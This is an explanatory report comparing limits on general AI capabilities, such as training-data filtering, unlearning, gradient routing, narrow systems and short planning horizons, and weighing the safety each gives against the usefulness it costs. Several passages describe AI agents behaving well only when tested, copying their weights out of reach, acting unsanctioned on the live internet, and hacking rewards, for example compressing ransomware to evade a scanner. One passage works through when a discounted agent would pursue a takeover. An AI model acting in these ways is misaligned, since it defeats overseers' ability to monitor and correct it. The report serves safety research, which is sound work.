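# Which capabilities of a general AI to limit: comparing safety gained with usefulness lost

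## What it means to limit an AI's capabilities

A general-purpose AI system is a computer program that can carry out a wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody specifically trained it for. Familiar examples are chatbots and software agents based on large language models. A single system of this kind can write code, explain a contract or troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. A capability limit is a deliberate restriction on what such a system can do. A developer might keep a subject out of its training, cap the speed at which it runs, or deny it access to a bank account. Each restriction rules out some ways the system could lead to catastrophe, but also reduces its usefulness, meaning the value of the tasks it can perform for its users and for society. People who agree that advanced AI is dangerous still disagree about which restrictions are worth the lost usefulness.

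### Ability and inclination

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which concerns machines far more intelligent than people. Bostrom divided the ways to prevent such a machine from doing harm into two groups. Motivation selection shapes what the machine is inclined to do, while capability control restricts what it can do, whatever its inclinations. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists four main kinds of capability control. Boxing limits the machine's contact with the outside world, incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating, and tripwires are tests that trigger a shutdown if it crosses some boundary. Stunting limits the machine's intellectual faculties or the information it can reach. A summary of the chapter published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute,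 gives slow hardware, a smaller memory and restricted data as examples of stunting. Bostrom doubted that anyone could judge how much to stunt a machine, but the category is still in use.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives a more recent pair of definitions that fits present-day systems better. A system's capabilities are the behaviours it can perform under ideal conditions, and its propensities are the behaviours it tends to display in real use. For example, a model may be able to explain how to make a toxin but almost never do so, because its developer trained it to refuse. The refusal is a propensity, so anyone who gets past it can still use the capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes researchers who bypassed filters on chemical weapons by claiming a legitimate research purpose. A model that never learned how to make the toxin can't be tricked into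 explaining it, but it also can't explain it to a toxicologist who has a legitimate reason to ask.

The *Playbook* also distinguishes capabilities from permissions (what a system is authorised to do) and affordances (the resources and opportunities around it), and recommends limiting permissions and affordances to what the task strictly requires. In this narrow sense, taking away a tool doesn't change a system's capabilities. Bostrom uses the term more broadly, counting boxing as capability control even though it changes nothing inside the machine. The broader sense is more useful for comparing limits, since a developer can often choose between removing a skill and withholding the tool that the skill needs.

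### What there is to limit, and where

At least seven capabilities could be limited. Knowledge is the facts and procedures a system can draw on, and breadth is the range of subjects and tasks it can handle. The planning horizon is how far ahead it considers consequences when it chooses an action. Speed is how quickly it works. Memory is what it carries over from one step or session to the next, and autonomy is how much it can do without a person approving each step. Overall intelligence is the hardest to define because everyday speech doesn't clearly distinguish it from knowledge.

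One way to pull the two apart comes from Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Two systems receive the same accessible knowledge and the same computing budget. Each proposes a ranked list of *k* hypotheses for a problem, and an agreed test accepts or rejects each hypothesis. The score of a list is

(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

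where aᵢ is 1 if the *i*-th hypothesis passes and 0 if it fails, and the weights w never increase down the list, so that a good first guess counts for at least as much as a good tenth one. The system with the higher expected score, over many problems from one field, is the more intelligent in that field. This is a narrow notion of intelligence (it says nothing about charm or cunning), but it makes clear that a system can be brilliant and ignorant at once.

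Accessible knowledge, in Luuk's sense, is whatever a system can read under its initial permissions, without running experiments or breaking into anything. A model that never met virology in training but can search the web therefore still has access to a good deal of virology. So it matters where a developer applies a limit, and there are five places to do it:

- **Training data.** In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before that stage begins.
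- **Weights.** These are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Unlearning alters them afterwards, so that the model no longer shows a particular piece of knowledge or skill.
- **Design.** The developer decides how large the model is, whether it keeps a memory between sessions, and how heavily its training rewards results that arrive late.
- **Running time.** Whoever operates the system can cap how fast it computes and how long it works on a task.
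- **Permissions.** The operator also decides which tools, accounts and actions the system may use.

Limits at the last two points work only as long as the operator chooses to keep them. Anyone can download, run and retrain the parameters of an open-weight model, so the operator may be someone the developer doesn't know, who can simply remove a speed cap or a list of forbidden tools. The effects of filtering and unlearning remain in the downloaded model, though retraining may undo them.

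### Two routes to catastrophe

Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system to do harm. For example, a small group might want to release a dangerous pathogen but lack the training to make one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose systems can give instructions for obtaining and constructing pathogens, simplify the technical procedures and help troubleshoot laboratory errors. Help with troubleshooting matters because it requires practical knowledge that people usually gain only by working in a laboratory. In one study, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The group would still have to buy equipment, get regulated materials and carry out the work, and some experts think these steps remain serious obstacles for novices.

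This route mostly requires the AI to have knowledge, plus enough intelligence to work out why an experiment failed. The group supplies the aim, the plan and the labour, so the AI needs no autonomy and only a very short planning horizon. A faster AI would help little, because the cultures grow at their own pace.

Loss of control is harm done by an AI system that its operators cannot stop and that pursues goals they did not intend. Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of part of its cloud computing, and training has given the agent an unintended goal. The agent behaves well whenever it detects a test, but in ordinary operation it rents servers elsewhere, copies its weights to them and disguises the traffic. When the staff notice and switch it off, the copies keep running.

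The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for such a scenario: the system has the necessary capabilities, it has a propensity to use them in this way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. The capabilities include long-term planning, deception, awareness of being tested, evasion of monitoring and self-replication. Researchers have observed parts of the scenario in laboratories. In one study, a model that had the chance to do so copied code and weights presented to it as its own to new servers. Experts disagree sharply about the full scenario. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch it in time.

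AI agents have already taken unsanctioned action outside the laboratory, though on a smaller scale. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents under evaluation had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a single cybersecurity challenge. The agents had needed only a task and an open internet connection to do this. Staff contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, so control was never lost in the sense relevant here.

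The two routes draw on different capacities:

| Capacity | Misuse: a group makes a pathogen | Loss of control: an agent copies itself out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Essential: biology and laboratory practice | Essential: computing, security, its own situation |
| Breadth | Little | Considerable |
| Planning horizon | Little: people do the planning | Essential |
| Speed | Little | Helps it to outpace the staff |
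| Memory | Helps over a long project | Essential, to keep a plan going |
| Autonomy | None | Essential |
| Overall intelligence | Enough to diagnose failures | High |

These entries are judgements about two scenarios, and other scenarios would change them. For instance, autonomy matters a great deal when a criminal delegates a cyberattack to an AI agent, even though this is misuse. Still, judging by the table, no single limit is likely to be best against every threat. Removing knowledge of pathogens would block the first scenario but barely affect the second, and requiring a person's approval for every action would do roughly the reverse.

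### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre uses a shorter list: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and task) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre draws these as overlapping circles and places the greatest danger, along with much of the commercial attraction, where all three are high. Aguirre considered that combination unique to humans when the essay appeared in early 2025. The other capacities roughly fit within these three. Aguirre counts planning as part of autonomy, and learning and memory as part of intelligence.

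A system can stay outside the triple overlap by lacking high autonomy, generality or intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow domain and has neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but neither general nor highly intelligent. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be highly autonomous and intelligent, but it would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it could only drive. Aguirre proposes building "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it stays outside the overlap and is controllable to a degree that matches its power.

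This is a persuasive picture of loss of control, and it is practical, because a developer can leave the danger zone by lowering any one of the three properties far enough, and can pick the one that the task needs least. It works much less well for misuse, because a malicious user can supply properties the system lacks, such as autonomy. Making a system narrow doesn't prevent misuse either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a tool designed to make molecules less toxic, which researchers repurposed, with trivial modifications, to make them more toxic. It also cites a study in which 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Such tools sit close to AlphaFold in Aguirre's diagram, well away from the overlap of the three properties.

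### The trade

One extreme is a system that can do anything. Aguirre imagines a fully general AI working in a research hospital, where it reads all the incoming patient data, keeps up with every new paper, proposes diagnoses and manages clinical trials. A crime syndicate could use the same system, with nearly the same skills, to hack, impersonate and blackmail thousands of victims at once.

In *Safe but useless*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) describes the other extreme, an agent that is safe but useless, for which he considers a rock the ideal model. He illustrates the problem with safety scissors, which can still do some damage if they are just sharp enough to cut paper. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber makes them harmless, but then they cannot cut paper. His AI example is a superintelligent system whose only output is a single yes-or-no bit. Once a separate program has verified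 a proof, the bit tells the operators that a given theorem follows from the standard axioms of set theory. The operators could very likely trust the bit, but Yudkowsky objects that nobody knows how to use it to save the world.

Scissors have only one property to adjust, their sharpness, so every gain in safety makes them less useful. An AI system has many abilities that can be limited separately, and *Superintelligence 13* asks whether this makes it easier or harder to stunt an AI by the right amount. It probably makes a good limit easier to find but harder to recognize. A model without virology is still just as good at tax returns, so the loss affects only a small group of users. However, the developer has to guess which of the remaining abilities could substitute for the missing one.

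One limit dominates another if it is at least as safe and at least as useful, and better on at least one count. Suppose a firm wants an agent to summarise invoices. Limit A prevents the agent from making payments. Limit B also prevents payments, but slows the agent to a tenth of its speed, which adds no safety in this job. A dominates B, so the firm can discard B without deciding how much money safety is worth.

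Most pairs of limits are harder to compare. Making a model unlearn virology protects more against misuse, while requiring a person to approve every action protects more against loss of control. S is then two quantities, and neither limit dominates until someone decides how to weigh one danger against the other. Usefulness also divides in two, because the first limit hinders a vaccine researcher who needs the virology and the second hinders an office that needs an agent to work overnight.

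When neither of two limits is better on both safety and usefulness, ranking them depends on three questions. How much risk does each limit remove, and of what kind? Does the limit still work when users try to retrain the model, or when the system uses another ability to make up for the missing one? How much usefulness is lost, counting both the tasks that people can no longer give the system and the benefits that arrive late or never?

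## Limiting what the system knows

Causing some catastrophes requires specialist knowledge that very few people need. Engineering a dangerous virus, for example, requires knowing a good deal of virology, while most people use chatbots for help with emails, code or homework. Supporters of knowledge limits conclude that a developer could leave that knowledge out of a model and almost nobody would notice.

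They also object that refusal training leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance*, a post from EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, calls such safeguards fragile because people keep finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past the refusals). It says the safeguards have little chance of working on a downloaded copy that no developer monitors.

The argument holds only if the dangerous knowledge comes from a small part of the training text that a developer can identify, and the model's other abilities don't depend on it. Both conditions are met fairly well for the biology of pathogens, but much less well for hacking.

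### Filtering the training text

To filter training data, a developer uses a classifier, a program that scores each document in the pretraining text for dangerous content. The developer drops the documents that score above a chosen threshold and trains a model from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold removes more dangerous text but also more harmless text.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of such a filter. The researchers wanted to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon. A large language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on such subjects, and 6,178 terms survived further checks. A simple text search then flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of about 410 million documents. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document. In the milder version,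 a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled examples read the flagged documents and put back those it classified as harmless. Even when the researchers used this second stage throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each, all on the same amount of text. They tested the models on WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of four-option questions on subjects close to weapons work. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while blind guessing scores 25%, so the researchers kept only 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone. They also used 1,076 questions in a second format, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The table gives the scores in per cent.

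| Test | No filter | Strict filter throughout | Strict filter, milder in the final stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Weapons-related biology, options not shown together | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The model trained with the strict filter scored no better than guessing in the harder format. In the multiple-choice format, it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, though some of that may come from skill at taking tests rather than knowledge of biology.

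General skills barely changed. The average fell by half a point under the strict filter and rose by almost two points under the milder one, so random variation between training runs probably matters more here than the filter does. However, these tests cover general knowledge, common sense and reading, so they measure little about harmless biology, the subject most at risk from a filter that removes too much. The models also had modest abilities. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until they reached 50% on the original WMDP questions, which test recall of facts rather than the ability to plan or troubleshoot an experiment.

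The same researchers also tried teaching the model false biology. They had another model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors and mixed the results into the training text. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and further training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit hints in the questions.

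In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the lead over random guessing. They found no significant drop in ordinary chemistry and biology, general knowledge, code or prose, though results in mathematics were noisier. When they made the filter more aggressive, performance in ordinary chemistry and biology suffered most.

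Three points is a small effect, but the unfiltered model had less than nine points to lose. The study also shows how hard it is to choose a good classifier in advance. Chen and colleagues tried six, and the most accurate on artificial test documents was a large model instructed to flag weapons content. But when they added it to the filter as a second stage, the filtered model did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one, apparently because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

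### Whether filtering works on larger models

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues did, but trained series of them, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, to see how the effect of filtering changes with size. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered whole documents and also individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Filtering tokens makes sense because dangerous material often appears inside harmless text. For example, an article about a water-saving greenhouse may contain one sentence about salmonella, and a token filter can hide that sentence and keep the rest.

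They measured the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match the document-filtered model with about a thirtieth of the computing, and the token-filtered model with about a seven-thousandth. Both gaps widened as model size increased. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in ordinary biology and had no noticeable effect in other subjects.

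In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters and offered a plausible explanation. A small model's success on virology papers comes mostly from knowing how English works, which it can learn from any English text. A larger model also learns facts specific to virology, which it can't learn from other text. If this is right, filtering should remove more from a frontier model than from any model in these experiments.

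Nobody has shown this in public. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered its open-weight model's pretraining data, especially to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues note that no developer that mentions such filtering gives details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked. Stella Biderman, who first proposed the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, told Fortune that the large companies could easily do this kind of research but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

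### Unlearning

A developer who has already trained a model can try unlearning instead, which is far cheaper than training again. A well-known method is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024 together with the WMDP questions. It works on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it reads a text and passes on to the next layer. The developer picks one layer and adjusts some of the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

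L = average over dangerous text of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over ordinary text of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the chosen layer's activation for text x in the model being adjusted, and h₀(x) is the activation in the original model. The vector u has a fixed random direction, c sets its length, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes every dangerous text towards the same meaningless activation, so the later layers receive no useful information. The second term penalises any change in how the model processes ordinary text.

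RMU therefore disrupts access to the knowledge but may leave much of it in the weights, which is why a little retraining usually brings it back. On tests without retraining, these methods compare well with filtering. O'Brien and colleagues tried a related technique, circuit breaking, which did slightly better than their filter on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse in the harder format. Both had a similarly small effect on general skills.

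### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous subject but controls which weights store that knowledge. Training changes a model's weights in small steps. At each step, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction and amount to change each weight to improve the model's predictions. In gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, the developer blocks part of the gradient when the text concerns the dangerous subject, so that the text changes only a reserved group of weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

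In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) and 64 of 4,096 other units. Training on biology articles could change only these reserved weights. For a sample of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to do without them.

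They compared the masked model with two models trained on filtered data. One filter dropped only biology articles, and the other also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model, and it kept more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences than the model trained with the stricter filter. It also lost a little general knowledge, about as much as a developer would lose by cutting the training computation by 5% or 6%.

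This method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling errors. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish, but deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model's Spanish was only as good as an ordinary model's would be after reading about one million tokens of Spanish. The reserved weights had already specialised in Spanish, so the unlabelled Spanish mostly changed those weights too. When a filter misses a document, that document trains the whole model.

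Roland and colleagues extended the idea to four subjects at once: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to the network for each subject. The developer can switch each module on or off, so a single training run produces 16 versions of the model. A developer would have to train 16 separate models to get the same versions by filtering.

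The researchers scored each version by comparing it with an ordinary model at earlier points in its training. A score of 0.6 on virology means that the version predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. When every training document had a correct label, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering. When only half of the documents were labelled, the score on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Much of what it takes to predict a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, so a model can score fairly high on a subject that it is supposed to lack.

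All of these scores measure how well a model predicts text, which is only a rough guide to what someone could do with the model. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, calls the results preliminary in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* and says it has not used the method in any of its production models.

### Why hacking is harder to remove

The most prominent attempt to remove hacking skill from a leading model did much less than the biology filters. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the class of models with about 3 trillion parameters (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's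 score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

The removal therefore roughly doubled the model's failure rate, but the model still succeeded four times out of five. Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.5 points over the old one, and the removal cut that gain by about a sixth. The difference would hardly matter to an attacker who can try again after a failure.

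The most likely reason is that hacking relies heavily on general programming skill. To write an exploit (a program that uses a flaw in other software), a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles unexpected input, write a program that supplies that input, and fix the program when it fails. Programmers use the same skills to find and fix ordinary bugs. A model can have these skills without ever having read about a cyberattack, and a developer who removed them would ruin the model for most of its paying users.

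O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well on scientific and engineering facts because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. Knowing how to make a particular virus more transmissible fits this description. But the ability to debug code comes from millions of documents, nearly all of them harmless.

However, Kimi K3.1 Pro is an imperfect test of pretraining filters. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from Moonshot's announcement that the new model shares its base with the older Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. If so, whatever the base model had learned about cyberattacks was still in the weights. Most of the jump from 33% probably came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. A developer who had also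 filtered the pretraining text might have achieved more.

The tests also differ, since WMDP mostly tests factual recall, whereas a hacking test requires the model to get something to work. Switching off GRAM's cybersecurity module made the model worse at predicting papers about security, but nobody knows whether it would have made a strong coding model worse at breaking into computers. In biology, a filtered model that can't recall a fact about a virus might still work out why an experiment failed if a user describes clearly what happened, and WMDP scores don't measure that ability.

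### Narrow systems

A developer could also leave out nearly everything and build a system that handles a single kind of task. The case for this depends on whether breadth is dangerous in itself or only because broad systems also tend to be skilled. Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, argue that skill and breadth contribute to risk separately. More skill makes a system harder to predict, because people who are worse at a task than the system can't fully foresee how it will go about it. A superhuman chess program surprises its opponents in this way, even though it can only move chess pieces. More breadth means it takes longer to establish that the system performs all its tasks safely. An office assistant of ordinary ability may handle wages, medical appointments and legal letters, and someone has to check each of these.

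Burden and Hernández-Orallo also see an advantage in breadth. They plot a system's success rate against task difficulty. The area under the curve measures capability, and the steepness of its fall measures generality. If two systems have the same area under their curves, the more general one solves every task up to a certain difficulty and almost none beyond it, while the other fails at some easy tasks and succeeds at some hard ones. The more general system is more predictable, and users can rely on it for any easy task.

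This advantage doesn't really count against narrow systems because, as the two researchers acknowledge, their measure of generality doesn't capture whether a system's tasks come from very different areas. A system that only plays chess could score high on it. Their first argument, however, about the burden of checking, concerns the range of subjects. It seems sound, but their example doesn't measure how much risk breadth adds. The example is a simple grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a pit, and they use it to define the quantities.

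People can misuse narrow tools too, so developers of narrow biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, have also filtered the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants, and ESM3-open's training data leaves out a large set of viral proteins.

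### Science without psychology

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described another way to limit a system's knowledge, called STEM AI. The system would learn science, engineering and mathematics but nothing about people. Hubinger reasoned that without a detailed model of human behaviour, it would be much worse at tricking its operators but could still design materials or prove theorems. Hubinger also wanted researchers to inspect the system's internal workings to check that it was thinking only about its technical problems.

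STEM AI removes knowledge of psychology but keeps virology, almost the opposite of a biological weapons filter. It guards against loss of control but does nothing to prevent misuse, because a terrorist would not need its help to understand people.

Knowledge of people is hard to filter out because it appears throughout the training text. O'Brien and colleagues could clear more than nine in ten documents with a quick search for technical terms. No list of terms would isolate psychology in the same way, because every novel, news report and online argument contains some, and even a physics paper shows what its writers wanted their colleagues to believe. The developer would have to select the few documents worth keeping and discard most of the text that gives today's models their general competence. The system would also struggle with requests that depend on guessing what someone means, which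 rules out most office work and teaching. STEM AI makes more sense as a specialised research tool than as a limit on a general assistant.

A less drastic proposal is to withhold facts about how developers train and test AI systems. An agent that behaves well only when it detects a test needs to know roughly what tests look like, and published research contains many examples. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out AI research papers that describe effective strategies for deception, sabotage or cheating on a reward, along with documents that encourage such behaviour. They hope this would make models less able and less inclined to misbehave.

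Filtering training data has removed factual knowledge in several experiments, but it has a poor record of changing a model's inclinations. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained on text with less toxic or harmful material were sometimes easier to trick after safety training, perhaps because a model needs to know something about bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to limit broad domains of knowledge better than it limits narrow behaviours. Removing knowledge of deceptive AI would also hinder safety research, because a model without that knowledge would be little help in designing tests to catch deception.

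### The cost to medicine and cyber defence

Few members of the general public want dangerous knowledge, but the users who do want it include the people who protect everyone else. Anthropic notes that virology also helps researchers create vaccines, and that knowledge of cybersecurity helps to patch flaws.

Current filters also remove a lot of harmless text. When O'Brien and colleagues tested their list of technical terms on a varied set of labelled documents, it caught 98% of the dangerous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. A random sample of the terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "microcephaly", a birth defect that some infections cause. The strict version of the filter removes any document that contains two such terms, so it must also remove a lot of ordinary medical writing. The second-stage classifier restores some of that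 writing but lets more dangerous text through.

When a filter removes a whole field, the model can give false answers about it instead of declining to answer. Rathi and Radford found this when they gave their filtered models common health questions from the public. One model answered that bone cysts are a type of bacteria, and another gave a fluent but false answer about dry lips and cancer. Such answers may harm patients, whereas wrong answers about weapons do little harm and might even slow an attacker down.

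A developer can reduce this danger by training the model to decline questions on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse health questions well, so a model can recognise a subject without knowing much about it. The model trained on text with medical tokens replaced by a blank marker refused these questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Document filtering worked worse, because the resulting model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models also had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another, which suggests that a developer could not easily let them answer questions on neurology but not on infectious disease.

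For cyber defence the trade is worse, because the same test score measures both the safety gained and the usefulness lost. Security staff often need a working exploit to convince others that a flaw is urgent. Any attacking ability that Kimi K3.1 Pro lost also made it less useful for this work. Attackers kept most of what they wanted, so defenders gave up some help for a fairly small gain in safety.

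Both losses would shrink if trusted users could have a fuller version of the model. This is the main purpose of GRAM, which would let a company leave the virology module on for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and switch it off for everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement: every user gets the filtered model, but trusted users' copies also have access to a restricted library. Either way, the company has to decide whom to trust and run the model on computers it controls.

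Open-weight models don't meet that second condition. A developer can delete the dangerous modules before publishing the weights, but then every user downloads the same reduced model, including a hospital that runs its own copy to keep patient records private. Roland and colleagues also warn that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly. Hacking and programming may be such a pair, based on the evidence from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

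## Limiting how far ahead it plans

Removing specialist knowledge does little to stop an agent that can use ordinary programming skills to copy itself out of its overseers' reach. Limiting how far ahead the agent plans might remove its reason to try. Deceiving overseers takes effort and risks discovery immediately, but benefits the agent only later, once they have stopped watching closely. Money, computing power and influence are also useful mainly for what an agent can do with them later. An agent that considers only near-term consequences therefore has little reason to deceive anyone or gather power.

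This helps against loss of control but hardly against misuse, where people do the planning.

### The arithmetic of discounting

In reinforcement learning, developers usually set the horizon with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its full value, so training pushes the system to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), and this sum is the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9, the system behaves roughly as if it counted the next 10 steps in full and ignored everything after them.

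Suppose a takeover would cost the system 1 unit of reward now and yield 100 units after 50 steps.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 50 steps away | Present value of the 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 0.077 | 7.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.605 | 60.5 |

When the discount factor γ is 0.9, the discounted payoff from a takeover is about half the loss from attempting it, so the system doesn't attempt it. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the payoff about 60 times the loss, and the system goes ahead.

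The switch comes at about γ = 0.912, where the effective horizon is only 11 steps although the prize is 50 steps away. The weights shrink but never reach zero, so a large enough prize can outweigh any discount, and control over the world's resources would presumably be a very large prize. A prize B times as large as its cost is worth pursuing from up to ln B / ln(1/γ) steps away, or roughly ln B effective horizons. At γ = 0.9, a hundredfold prize is worth pursuing from 43 steps away and a millionfold prize from 131. *Dual dynamic programming for stochastic programs over an infinite horizon* (2023) derives a formula of the same form for how far ahead a planner must look to come close to the best plan.

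A developer can close this gap by capping the reward for any single step. If no step can earn more than 1 unit, then at γ = 0.9 all the rewards from step 50 onwards are together worth at most 0.05 units today. A hard cut-off, which gives weight to the next few steps and none to later ones, also works.

A short horizon makes a system less useful because discounting depends only on when a reward arrives, so it discourages honest investments as much as takeovers. A system with γ = 0.9 would also not spend 1 unit of effort on careful documentation that saves 100 units of work 50 steps later.

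### Objective, search and task length

A developer who wants a system that doesn't plan far ahead could shorten the time horizon in its training objective, make it search less deeply when it acts, or avoid giving it long tasks. People often confuse these limits, but they restrict different things.

The training objective determines which actions training reinforces. If γ is zero, an action gets no credit for anything that happens later. The objective shapes what the system is inclined to do, so in Bostrom's terms, changing it is closer to motivation selection than to capability control. The system may still be able to plan a year ahead if someone asks.

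Some systems choose an action by simulating possible futures. The operator can change their search depth, the number of steps they simulate, without retraining them. *HaM-World* (2026), a paper on such planners, contrasts them with DreamerV3, an agent whose official version imagines sequences of 15 steps during training but does no such planning when it acts. By then it has learned which actions tend to work out well. A system that searches only a few steps ahead can therefore still pursue long-term aims. For example, a chess program that looks only one move ahead, but rates each position by the chance of eventually winning, still plays for checkmate.

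A cap on task length limits what the system is permitted to do. For example, the operator might end every job after an hour. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a similar rule, based on how much an agent does on its own. A cap restricts how far the system can get in one job but doesn't change its goals, and users may be able to chain short jobs into a long one.

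### How MONA works

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to train an agent with a very short horizon that can still carry out long tasks. The method targets multi-step reward hacking. An agent hacks its reward when it earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it, and the hack is multi-step when an early action is useful only because of what it makes possible later.

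In one example, an agent learning to make money with a computer discovers ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, and the developer penalises the agent whenever that happens. Ordinary reinforcement learning might then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Compressing a file earns nothing directly, but training credits it for the profit that follows.

MONA cuts that link between an action and its later rewards:

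1. The developer divides the work into steps small enough for an overseer to judge.
2. The agent takes a step and receives any immediate reward, r.
3. The overseer, who may be a person or another model, predicts how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. This prediction is a second reward, a. The overseer must make it without seeing how the step turns out.
4. Training adjusts the agent to increase r + a for that step alone. Later rewards have no effect on it.

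The method amounts to setting γ to zero and relying on the overseer's foresight instead. Compressing the code would get the agent no reward, even if the overseer doesn't suspect a trick, because the overseer sees no reason why a compressed file is better. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer. The overseer gives this approval during training, so nobody has to approve each action once the agent is in use.

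### What happened in the tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, giving both methods the same rewards at each step. Two of them had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024.

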